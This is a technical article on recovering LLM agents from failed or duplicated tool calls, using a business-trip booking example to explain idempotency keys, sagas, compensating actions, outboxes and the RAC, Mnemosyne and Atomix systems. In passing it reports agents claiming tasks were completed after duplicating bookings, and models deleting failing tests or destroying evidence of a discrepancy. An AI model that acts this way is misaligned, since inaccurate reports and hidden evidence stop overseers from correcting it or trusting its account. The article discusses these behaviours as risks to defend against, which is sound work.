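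One published formula has this weakness. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as

*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

where the payload is the call's arguments and the timestamp bucket is the time rounded to some interval. This works while the software that computed the key keeps it for its own retries. If the model issues the call afresh, a reworded argument changes the key, and so does the passage into the next interval. The formula can also fail in the opposite direction. If the company really wants two identical rooms and the agent books them within one interval, both requests carry the same key and the hotel supplies only one.

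It is safer for the runtime to generate a random key when it first accepts a call, store it in the log and never show it to the model. There is no good reason to let the model choose between keys, and it may choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out call with its valid key and, in most runs, an invalid key as well. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in 10 of 40, used the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. The other two models chose correctly every time. The experiment covered only four software tasks, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

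After a restart, the runtime should settle the unfinished log entries before it calls the model. It resends the stored arguments with the stored key, then passes the result to the model as if the reply had been slow. It is harder to handle a model that proposes a second hotel booking while the first is unresolved, because ordinary code has to decide whether this is a new purchase or the old one reworded. Li's simulated tools carry a description, hidden from the agent, of which fields identify an action's intent. For a hotel booking, these could be the trip, the traveller and the nights, but not the hotel's name or any remarks. The runtime would hold a second call that matches on those fields until it has determined the outcome of the first.

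### What durable execution engines guarantee

Developers can get some of this from *durable execution engines* such as Temporal, Restate and DBOS, which save the result of each completed step and resume the task from the last one after a crash. If the engine also saves each response from the model, it can replay the stored response, so the wording stays the same.

*LogAct* argues that these engines assume a sequence of steps fixed in advance, which an agent doesn't have. Saving the model's responses mostly solves this problem for crashes, but it doesn't help when the engine reports a timeout to the model and the model writes a new call, or when an employee gives up waiting and starts the whole task again.

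The engines also can't guarantee that an outside service acts only once. DBOS's *How Workflows Work* first says that each function executes exactly once, but its detailed guarantee is that the engine tries each step at least once and never repeats it after it completes. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes how a step can take effect twice. A worker process charges a card but crashes before reporting this to the engine, which has no record of the charge and runs the step again. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at DBOS, concede in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* that an engine that doesn't know whether a request succeeded can do little but resubmit it and rely on the service to recognize the duplicate.

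AWS lets developers make the opposite trade-off by combining its more cautious mode with a ban on retries, so that a step runs at most once. Its documentation also says that the step runs "exactly once", which is too strong, because the step never runs if a crash occurs between the checkpoint and the call. The company avoids a second hotel charge, but the hotel may never be booked.

An engine can at least keep the key stable. AWS tells developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, because a key generated outside one changes when the engine replays the task. Temporal suggests making the key from the run and step identifiers. That key stays the same across retries within a run, but if an employee starts the trip again, the new run has a new key.

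### Checking before a retry

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the runtime has to find out whether the first call worked before retrying. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that does this. After an unclear reply, it waits, then checks whether the intended result exists. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper resends the call only if the answer is false. The check has to cover the whole result, because an invoice row can exist but have the wrong amount.

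They compared the wrapper with an agent told to retry immediately, without checking or using keys. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on simulated tools and could retry each call at most once. One task was to activate a customer account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The chance of a timeout was 5%, 20% and 35% at the low, medium and high fault levels. Delayed visibility, partial success and conflicting changes were each no more likely than a timeout. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

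| Task | Faults | Success, immediate retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

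The invoice results show why success rates are a poor measure of safety. At the high fault level, the agent that retried immediately completed 96% of its tasks and duplicated something in 76% of them. The reduction in duplicates was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions were customer activation at the low and medium fault levels, where the reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.050 and 0.062), although the paper's summary calls it significant throughout.

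In a separate test on customer activation, a version that checked but never retried did best, with about 80% success and 20% duplicates. The full wrapper had 72% and 28%, and immediate retry had 58% and 42%. So most of the benefit came from checking. The published algorithm has a flaw that anyone copying it should fix. It never reads the reply to its last retry, so with a limit of one retry it reports failure even when that retry succeeds. It also reports failure when the last check returns "unknown", which could lead someone to book the room again.

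The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, since few developers would tell an agent to retry blindly. Li tried a similar wrapper on four recent models that could check for themselves, and it changed the share of episodes with exactly the right effects by at most three percentage points. Li also proved that no amount of checking is enough by itself. Suppose the hotel never received the request in one case, and the request is stuck in a queue in another. Every check gives the same answer in both cases until the queued request goes through. A policy that rebooks within time *T* in the first case will therefore also rebook in the second, and the company gets two rooms whenever the queue delay exceeds *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time a new booking takes to become visible.

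Waiting solves this if the service publishes a maximum processing time. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, allowing two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of Li's episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, allowing an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. Having the runtime attach keys automatically gave the right result in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

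For a hotel with no keys and no published limit, the runtime should stop and ask a person to contact the hotel. It should also switch off automatic retries in the software library that sends the request. In Li's tests, these retries cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50% because they repeated the action before any error reached the model. Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so the person shouldn't have to rely on the agent to report a problem. The runtime can instead list every log entry without an outcome, and it should count the €380 as spent until someone settles the question.

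## Reversing a half-finished task with compensating actions

Once the log shows which bookings went through, the company can start cancelling them. Suppose again that the agent has booked the €420 flight and the €380 hotel, and the rental firm then rejects the car booking. The runtime has to cancel two bookings at two companies. It needs rules for which to cancel first, what to send each company, and what to do if one refuses.

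### The saga

The standard procedure comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long-lived transactions, which hold on to database resources for so long that they delay shorter ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a *saga*, and letting other programs' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either all the transactions in a saga complete or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did.

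In the usual notation, a saga has steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If every step succeeds, the sequence is

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

and if step *T*ⱼ fails, it is

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁

The second sequence has no *C*ⱼ because, in this model, a failed step has no lasting effect. After a timeout, the step may have taken effect, so an agent's runtime has to check before treating it as failed.

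Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, describe a runtime that stores a compensating action when each step completes. If a later step fails, the runtime runs the stored actions. If the whole task succeeds, it can discard them. For a business trip, it is better to keep them until the employee has travelled, because the meeting may be called off after the trip is booked.

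A saga can also recover forwards. Colombo and Pace define backward recovery as returning to an earlier correct state before continuing, and forward recovery as correcting the current state and carrying on from there. Here, backward recovery means cancelling the hotel and flight, and forward recovery means trying a second rental firm. The agent has €200 left, so any suitable car up to that price would save the trip and avoid the €60 cancellation fee. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* gives a similar example, in which a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft lets the customer decide whether to give up on the trip.

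Many tasks have a point after which they can't be undone. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls this point the pivot. Steps before the pivot need compensating actions, and steps after it must be safe to retry until they succeed. Until someone checks the rental firm's cancellation terms, the car booking is the pivot of the business trip, so the agent is right to book the car after the flight and hotel. If it booked the car first and the hotel was full, the company could lose €150 on a car it no longer needed.

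### Cancelling the hotel and the flight

| Step | Outcome | Compensating action | What the action needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: book the flight, €420 | Booked | *C*₁: cancel the flight | The airline's booking reference | €60 |
| *T*₂: book the hotel, €380 | Booked | *C*₂: cancel the hotel | The hotel's booking reference | Nothing before the deadline |
| *T*₃: book the car, €150 | Refused | None | – | Nothing |

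The runtime runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. The company gets back €380 from the hotel and €360 from the airline, and the failed trip has cost it €60.

Developers can pair each booking with a cancellation in advance, but they can't supply the booking reference, because it doesn't exist until the hotel replies. The runtime takes the reference from the log. The model's context is a poor place to keep it, because a long task can push early details out, and the model may overlook those that remain. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a system for planning and carrying out tasks as sagas, stores confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model. The same record helps with rebooking, for example when a delayed flight means changing the hotel dates.

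Compensating actions usually run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace illustrate this with an online bookshop that removes a book from its stock count, packs it, and then fails to find a courier. The shop has to unpack the book before it raises the stock count again. If it raised the count first and the unpacking failed, it would be offering a book that was still in a parcel.

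Cancelling the trip costs €60 in either order if both cancellations succeed, but the order matters if one fails. If the runtime cancels the flight first and the hotel then refuses a refund, the company is left with a hotel room and no flight. If the runtime tries the hotel first and the hotel refuses, the company still has the flight, and someone can decide whether to keep the trip.

Compensations don't always have to run in reverse order, though. Microsoft notes that some can run in parallel and that others should run earlier, for example if one data store is more sensitive to inconsistency. Deadlines are another good reason to change the order. If free cancellation of the hotel lasts until Friday but the airline's refund offer ends in ten minutes, the runtime should contact the airline first, provided the company has already decided to abandon the trip.

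### What other programs see in the meantime

Unlike a database transaction, a saga has no isolation. Other programs can read each step's changes as soon as the step commits, which may be long before the task finishes, and they may act on a change that the saga later reverses.

Suppose the money for the trip comes from a departmental account holding €3,000, which a second agent also uses. The first agent's bookings reduce the balance to €2,200, and the second agent then spends €500, leaving €1,700. If the first agent's runtime compensates by writing back the balance it saved at the start, the account shows €3,000 and omits the second agent's spending, an error called a lost update. Adding the €740 refund to the current balance instead gives the correct final balance of €2,440, whether the second agent spends its €500 before or after the refund.

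The second agent could also have read the €2,200 balance and turned down a €2,400 purchase that the department could afford once the refund arrived. Database engineers call this a dirty read. Microsoft's remedies include marking a record as in progress, so that other programs don't rely on it, and rereading a value immediately before changing it. These work for the company's own ledger, but the company doesn't control the hotel's or airline's records.

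### Who works out the recovery

In an ordinary saga, programmers write the steps and their compensating actions in advance, but nobody can write every recovery an agent might need. The simplest solution is to tell the model in its prompt to clean up after a failure. This requires no new software, but recovery then depends on the same model that may have caused the failure, when its context is full of errors and retries.

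In SagaLLM, the model writes a plan first. In Chang and Geng's example, a user wants to go from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The model drafts itineraries, the user picks one, and the system turns it into five bookings, each with a matching cancellation. The system also records in a graph which bookings depend on others. If a flight fails, it can use the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depended on that flight, then replan only that part of the trip. Separate agents with short contexts check the results, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to check its own work.

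Their theoretical argument for these outside checks appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove and have little bearing on whether a model can spot an error in a travel plan. The experiments are better evidence. In one from March 2025, Claude 3.7 had to rearrange a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and put dinner half an hour late, although the prompt ruled out all three. Models have improved much since then, and rearranging a dinner differs from cancelling bookings, so the test is weak evidence about recovery itself.

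Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let the agent choose its steps freely and hand recovery to a separate program that works from a log. Developers can add RAC to an existing agent without rewriting it. If the rental firm rejects the car, RAC proceeds as follows:

1. An interceptor, which is code that sits between the agent and its tools, has already logged the flight and hotel calls as pending, and then as completed, together with their results. It now marks the car call as failed and alerts the recovery manager.
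2. The manager uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the failure is temporary. If it may be, the manager retries the call, waiting between attempts.
3. If retrying doesn't help, the manager asks a language model for an alternative tool call and runs it. Here, that could be a booking with another rental firm.
4. If that fails too, the manager rolls back. It reads the completed calls from the log, works out their order, and compensates dependent steps first. For each call it finds the compensating tool, takes the arguments from the logged inputs and outputs, and runs it.
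5. The interceptor adds a summary of all this to the agent's context.

The summary matters because the agent usually keeps working after a rollback. Perera and colleagues describe a task in which one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and a second agent then charges a change fee. If the hotel change fails and RAC reverses the flight change, the second agent can see from the summary that it should not charge the fee.

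In the second step, the published pseudocode counts any call that returns an error as failed, even if the call succeeded and only the reply was lost. A retry without an idempotency key can then book a second car. The rollback covers only completed calls, so it would apparently also miss a booking that the log wrongly lists as failed.

### How RAC finds the compensating tool

RAC looks for pairs of tools, such as book_flight and cancel_flight, that a developer has listed in the agent's settings or a tool's author has declared through MCP. If it finds none, it prompts a language model to look for a tool that can undo the action.

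To declare compensating actions through MCP, Perera and colleagues added an annotation called x-compensation-tool, whose value is the name of another tool on the same server. In their example, the definition of book_flight sets the annotation to cancel_flight, and any agent that connects to the server can read it. This is a sensible place for the information because the airline's developers know best which call cancels a booking, and they only have to write it down once.

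The annotation addresses only one of the six questions a recovery label should cover. It doesn't give a deadline, a fee, or which part of the booking reply to pass to the cancellation tool. If the developer hasn't supplied that mapping, RAC uses a language model to infer it. As with other annotations, a client should ignore this one if it comes from a server the client doesn't trust, because RAC would otherwise call whatever tool the server named.

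Perera and colleagues describe the recovery manager as deterministic, which is true of its logging and ordering. In most of their experiments, however, a language model chose the compensating tools and their arguments. A company that wants predictable recovery should specify those tools and arguments itself.

### RAC's results

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and the same agent given recovery instructions and examples. All four used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted each problem three times. The first set of problems came from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks.

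| Domain | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecoms | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

These success rates also count an agent as successful if it declines the task and leaves no side effects, so they don't show how many tasks were completed. In telecoms, SagaLLM completed 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used 176,000 tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM. In the airline and retail domains, completion figures exist only for RAC, at 81% and 89%, so the two systems can't be compared.

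A second set came from REALM-Bench, a collection of planning problems. Where the prompt described the possible failures, nearly every method succeeded, and the methods differed mainly in how much time and how many tokens they used. On one problem, SagaLLM took almost eleven minutes and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. The paper gives conflicting results for another problem, P6. The main results show RAC succeeding in all three runs, but a later table shows it succeeding in only one of three with the same model.

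The most relevant tests are three new tasks with failures that the prompt did not mention. In P12, machines break down temporarily while the agent is scheduling jobs on them, and retrying works. In P13, the breakdown is permanent, so the agent has to stop and leave no half-finished work behind. In P14, the agent books flights for three people one at a time, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. Perera and colleagues also ran these tasks with GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model.

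| Task | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| P13 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| P14 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

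RAC succeeded every time on P12 and P13, though with GPT-5.4 a recovery prompt did just as well. No method was reliable on P14, which is the closest to the business trip. RAC succeeded on it twice with Gemini, the weaker model, and never with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations, but it could easily be chance. If two successes fell at random among the six runs, both would land in the Gemini group one time in five.

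RAC also carried out about 15 compensations on P14 with Gemini, when two would have been enough. Presumably the agent kept rebooking after each rollback. At €60 per cancelled flight, 15 cancellations would cost €900, so a company should limit how many times a task can book and cancel before a person reviews it.

The researchers also tried hand-written compensation pairs on the other tasks, where they did not change the number of successes. They report no result for these pairs on P14, which would have been the best test, so it is unclear whether the failures came from the language model's choice of cancellation calls or from something else.

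The comparison with SagaLLM also calls for some caution, because the results come from a competitor's reconstruction of the system. Perera and colleagues could not get the published code to run, and the SagaLLM team did not reply to their message. They wrote one missing part from the paper's description, changed the prompts and repaired errors in the code that the system generated. They did publish the modified version.

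SagaLLM was also limited to three rounds of planning and a million tokens, and most of its failures on the new tasks came from hitting a limit. Removing the limits made things worse. In one P13 run, SagaLLM replanned ten times, used five million tokens and ran 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. Even if the original code would have done better, this is a good reason never to let a model replan against real booking services without a cap.

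### Tools with no compensating action

If RAC can't find a compensating tool, it treats the call as having no side effects and moves on. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would interfere with harmless tools, such as a command that prints text on the screen. They acknowledge that the rule is a simplification.

RAC's default of treating an action with no compensating tool as having nothing to undo is dangerous for an agent that spends money or discloses data. Nobody can write a tool that unsends an email, so RAC would treat the confirmation email like a flight search. After rolling back the trip, it could report that everything had been reversed while the employee still expected to travel.

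The runtime can solve this by using the labels from the earlier classification. It can skip read-only tools, so the user isn't troubled over harmless commands, and list every other call that has no compensating action as not reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also requires explicit authorization before an agent takes an action that nobody can compensate for. It treats permission to act as permission to compensate, so the runtime doesn't have to request new authority during a failure, but this works only if the token is still valid when the runtime compensates.

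RAC also reverses every completed call in the task, even those unrelated to the failure. For the business trip, that means paying €60 to cancel a flight when the employee might have been happy to take a taxi from the airport. If the alternatives fail and cancelling costs money, the manager should stop and ask before cancelling.

### Checking a proposed recovery before it runs

Whoever proposes the recovery, ordinary code can check it first. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, call their version of this *Agentic Transaction Processing*. The model can only make proposals, and a proposal takes effect only if it passes a fixed set of rules. The check has five steps:

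1. Read the proposal, including its idempotency key and the records it would affect.
2. Look up the current state, leaving out anything that a later action has cancelled or replaced.
3. Apply the rules. These cover permitted changes of status, outdated assumptions, dependencies between actions and the safety of compensations.
4. If another proposal affects the same records, handle the two one after the other or reject one.
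5. Add the accepted proposal to the log, or record why it failed.

One rule rejects any compensation that would undo an action while another action still depends on it. If the company has declared that the hotel depends on the flight, the runtime will block the flight's cancellation while the hotel booking stands, so the model can't cancel them in the wrong order. A budget rule would reject a €250 replacement car because it would bring the trip's total to €1,050.

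Another rule stops a repair from hiding the problem that prompted it. Evidence of the problem must stay available unless a check confirms that the problem is solved. A model told to fix a failing test can delete the test instead, and an agent faced with a discrepancy in the accounts could delete the entry that reveals it. When Chang and Geng tried 20 repairs that destroyed evidence and eight valid ones, Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted all eight.

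They prove that the quality of the model can't affect whether the accepted actions obey the rules, and they acknowledge that this is simple once one trusts the check. The guarantee holds only if no code can bypass the check, and it doesn't cover hazards that the rules omit. For example, if a company forgets to declare that the hotel booking depends on the flight, the guarantee doesn't ensure that they are cancelled in the right order.

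Chang and Geng compared the design with current practice by running four cases on the workflow engine Temporal: a valid repair, a plan based on outdated information, a repair that destroyed evidence, and a compensation that stranded a dependent action. Temporal committed all four with ordinary safeguards, but only the valid repair when the additional check was in place. The ordinary safeguards had no rules against these faults, so the result mostly confirms that the new rules work. A developer could write similar rules without adopting Mnemosyne.

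The tests with real models give a better idea of how many bad proposals the check has to catch. Four models, one each from the Claude and GPT families and two from DeepSeek, responded to ten disruptions in the middle of a task. Of the 40 proposals, the check accepted 24 and rejected 16, and none of the accepted ones broke the rules. All the tests came from one family of planning problems, so the 40% rejection rate may not apply to bookings. In a separate test, the check reduced throughput by only 5% to 7%.

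In the business trip example, the weak point is the connection to outside services. Mnemosyne records an accepted action before it queues the call to the outside service, so the log can contain a cancellation that the hotel then refuses. The system is designed to return the refusal as a new observation, which leads to a new proposal, but Chang and Geng did not test this. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a related transaction design and describes Mnemosyne as a suitable base for it. Its design would add trusted capture of the facts behind each decision, safeguards that hold until the commit is complete, and a receipt recorded together with the effect.

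### When a cancellation fails

Cancellations go through the same unreliable services as bookings, so some will fail. If the hotel's server is briefly unavailable, the runtime can try again, provided that repeating the request is harmless. Microsoft advises recording progress after each compensation, so that a restarted runtime resumes at the hotel cancellation instead of starting over. If repeated attempts fail, the system should move the request to a dead-letter queue, which holds requests it could not process, and alert a person.

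RAC's published pseudocode handles this poorly. It returns an error at the first compensation that fails and skips the rest. That is reasonable if the rest depend on the failed one, but otherwise the company can miss a refund deadline on one booking because of a fault at a different company. The runtime should continue with independent compensations and pause only those that the failure affects.

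The runtime should handle a refusal differently from an outage. If the hotel replies that the free-cancellation deadline has passed, retrying is pointless, and the cost of abandoning the trip rises from €60 to as much as €440. Booking a car from another firm, for up to the €200 left in the budget, now looks much better by comparison. The runtime should pause before cancelling the flight and ask the employee or a manager to choose between the two options.

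In theory, a compensating action can have its own compensating action. In the trip example, this would mean rebooking the hotel after cancelling it. Colombo and Pace found that many formal models allow this but real cases rarely need it.

Circumstances can also change while the runtime is still cancelling. For example, the airline might call off the flight, which could entitle the company to a full refund without the €60 fee. Mnemosyne then discards the unfinished repair, adds the new event to a list of unresolved events, and requires the next proposal to account for the whole list. In 12 simulated interruptions, it rejected every outdated repair and lost no events. The simulation did not include machine failures.

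The alert should include the booking reference, the error, the amount at stake, the cancellation deadline and a list of what the runtime has already cancelled. It should also arrive early enough for the recipient to act. If free cancellation ends at 18:00, the runtime should stop retrying and raise the alert by early afternoon, so that someone still has time to phone the hotel.

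## Holding back actions that cannot be undone

The company cannot take back the confirmation email once the employee has read it, but it can choose when to send it. If the runtime waits until the flight, hotel and car bookings have all succeeded, the employee never receives a confirmation for a trip that could not be fully booked. Waiting can also save money on the bookings, if the seller will hold a seat or a payment before finalizing the sale.

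### An outbox for the confirmation email

An *outbox* is a database table of messages that a program has yet to send. Without one, the runtime would have to mark the trip as confirmed in the company's database and contact the mail server separately. A crash between the two could leave the employee with no email about a confirmed trip, or with an email about a trip that the database never recorded. arc42's *transactional outbox* describes the standard remedy, which works like this for the trip:

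1. When the log shows all three bookings as confirmed, the runtime writes the trip's new status and the email in a single database transaction. The database saves both or neither.
2. A separate program, the relay, looks for unsent messages and passes them to the mail server.
3. When the server acknowledges the email, the relay marks it as sent.

If the relay crashes between the last two steps, it sends the email again when it restarts. Richardson, in *Pattern*, therefore advises receivers to recognize repeats, for example by tracking the IDs of messages they have already processed. An employee can tolerate a duplicate confirmation, but a payment order sent from an outbox to a bank needs an idempotency key so that the bank doesn't pay it twice.

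An ordinary outbox releases a message as soon as the local transaction commits, whatever has happened at the airline, so the company has to add the condition that all three bookings stand. If the agent asks to send the email earlier, the runtime should keep the draft and tell the agent that the email is queued rather than sent. Drafts can also go out of date. If the runtime switches to another rental firm after the agent writes the email, the employee will look for the wrong desk at the airport. It is safer to fill in a template from the log when sending the email.

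### Try-confirm-cancel

The bookings happen on other companies' servers, so delaying them requires those companies' cooperation. In the *try-confirm-cancel* pattern, a service first reserves something and later confirms or cancels the reservation. Pardon and Pautasso showed in *Atomic Distributed Transactions* how to do this across ordinary web services without extending HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use.

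In the trying stage, the runtime sends a request to the airline, the hotel and the rental firm. Each reserves a seat, a room or a car and returns a web address for the reservation. If all three succeed, the runtime sends a confirmation to each address. If the rental firm refuses, the runtime cancels the other two reservations, and the seat and room go back on sale. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes the same sequence in a current product. The failed trip now costs nothing, because the airline never sold the €420 ticket and has no €60 fee to charge.

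Reservations expire if no confirmation arrives in time, which stops a crashed runtime from blocking a seat forever. But if the airline confirms and the hotel's reservation then lapses before its confirmation arrives, the company has a flight and no room. Before it confirms anything, the runtime should check that the earliest expiry leaves enough time for retries. It still needs compensating actions in case one confirmation fails.

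The company can't make an airline that only sells tickets support this reserve-then-confirm pattern. A hotel rate with free cancellation comes close, but if the runtime crashes before cancelling the booking, the company owes €380 once the deadline passes, whereas an unconfirmed reservation would lapse.

### Authorising a card and capturing the money later

Card payments have a similar two-stage process. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* explains that a merchant can *authorise* a payment, which reserves the money on the customer's card, and *capture* it later, which collects the money. Cancelling before capture releases the hold, so no refund is needed.

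Suppose the company books through a travel site that takes one payment for the whole trip. The site authorises €950, tries to reserve the flight, hotel and car, and captures the full amount if all three reservations succeed. If there are no cars left and the employee agrees to go without one, the site captures €800, which automatically releases the other €150. Most payments allow only one capture, so the site should wait for the rental firm's answer before it captures any money.

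Holds on online purchases usually last seven days, but holds on Visa payments that the merchant initiates last only four days and 18 hours. Stripe and the card networks decide who initiated a payment partly from signs that the cardholder took part. An agent using a stored card may produce few of those signs, so its payments may be treated as merchant-initiated. The site should read the deadline that Stripe attaches to each charge instead of assuming a week.

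Stripe suggests extending a hold by placing a new one before releasing the old one, but some banks then hold the money twice for a few days. Two €950 holds need €1,900 of credit, so the second would fail on a card with a €1,000 limit. Some payment methods, including US bank debits, don't support separate capture. Afterpay, which lets customers pay in instalments, collects the first instalment at authorisation and refunds it if the merchant never captures the payment.

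The merchant decides whether to authorise a payment first and collect it later, so the buyer can only look for merchants that do this. A hold on the money is also separate from a hold on an airline seat. If the airline issues the ticket as soon as the authorisation succeeds, its cancellation fee may apply before it has collected the fare.

### How Atomix decides when to release an effect

When several agents work on the same trip, one agent's email can be wrong because another has just changed a booking. Atomix, the runtime that sends reservations immediately and holds emails back, was also designed for this situation. It groups tool calls whose effects belong together into a transaction, which goes through four stages.

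During execution, an adapter, a small piece of code around each tool, records which resources the call reads or changes and the call's reversibility class. The airline and hotel receive their requests at once, and the agent gets their real replies. The adapter holds the email call and returns a notice that the message is queued.

The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, **seals** (closes) the list of reads and effects once every call has finished or been cancelled. If a tool tries to add another effect after this, the runtime aborts the transaction.

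**Frontier check.** The runtime checks whether any earlier work on the same resources is still unfinished.

**Settlement.** If the transaction passes, the runtime accepts the bookings as final and sends the email. If it aborts, the runtime discards the email and cancels the bookings.

The frontier check depends on two numbers. Each transaction *T* has an epoch *e*(*T*), which gives its place in the order of work. (If its calls have different epochs, the highest one counts.) Each resource *r* has a frontier, a counter that only goes up. The orchestrator may raise *frontier*(*r*) to *e* only after every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. The rule is that

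*T* commits when *frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* it touched.

The runtime also keeps a version number for each resource and raises it whenever a transaction that changed the resource commits. If a transaction has read a version that is no longer current, the runtime aborts and retries the transaction.

Suppose agent A moves the hotel stay from 10–12 June to 11–13 June because a client postponed the meeting. At the same time, agent B arranges an early check-in and prepares an email telling the employee about it. A has epoch 1 and B has epoch 2.

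| Event | Frontier | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both read the dates 10–12 June | 1 | 0 | Both have seen version 0 |
| B requests early check-in for 10 June, queues its email and seals | 1 | 0 | B waits, because 1 < 2 |
| A moves the stay to 11–13 June, seals and commits | 1 | 1 | A passes, because 1 ≥ 1 |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 2 | 1 | B passes the frontier check but has read an old version |
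| The runtime aborts B | 2 | 1 | It withdraws the check-in request and discards the email |

B then restarts with epoch 3, reads the new dates and requests early check-in for 11 June. The employee never receives the email about 10 June, but the hotel did see the request for the wrong day because reversible actions go out immediately.

The published pseudocode seems to miss one case, because it raises the version number on a commit but not on an abort. If B read the new dates from the hotel and A's change then failed and was reversed, B would apparently pass the version check with dates that no longer applied. Implementations should also raise the number after a reversal.

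The rule also relies on the orchestrator to raise the frontier correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised it too early, all 200 trials committed out of order, and when they never raised it, all 200 waited indefinitely. Raising the frontier late therefore delays actions but does not let them commit out of order.

### How well Atomix worked

The main recovery test used 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, far above any normal rate. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or unrepaired effects. Atomix succeeded on 57% of the tasks. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the work, succeeded on 53%, one task fewer. The other six methods, including sagas, scored between 0% and 7%.

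Atomix's lead over simpler methods depends on how faults are distributed over time. With a fault rate of about 12% and faults in bursts of three, it succeeded on 20 of 30 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent with no transaction system. Real outages often come in bursts, so the 57% result probably overstates what a company would gain.

Atomix did better at holding back emails. Mohammadi and colleagues counted the emails that still went out when a task had to abort. They ran 500 trials per method, 100 for each of five causes: a tool failure, a discarded alternative plan, outdated data, a rejection by a final check, and a timeout.

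| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with emails wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Saga | 400 |
| No transaction system | 500 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails in a matching set of valid tasks, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking every email. The saga result is worse than it needs to be, since a careful developer would put the email last. Try-confirm-cancel matched Atomix's result but needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

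In a combined stress test, four agents cancelled and modified the same two orders and then sent confirmations, with faults in between. A run was clean if it had no conflicting changes, outdated commits, wrongly sent confirmations or duplicates.

| Method | Clean runs, 10% faults | Clean runs, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 84% | 65% |
| Check for outdated data, then retry | 82% | 62% |
| One lock for the whole workflow | 81% | 62% |
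| Try-confirm-cancel | 79% | 63% |
| Saga | 68% | 24% |
| No transaction system | 67% | 17% |
| Checkpoint replay | 63% | 25% |

The top four are statistically tied. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is the best choice because each of the others adds overhead, such as an average wait of 96 milliseconds for the workflow lock. That wait matters in a busy system with dozens of agents, but it is negligible for a company whose agents rarely touch the same trip, and a lock is much easier to build and audit than Atomix. The researchers also tested their own versions of all the rival methods, not finished products.

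### Two irreversible actions at different services

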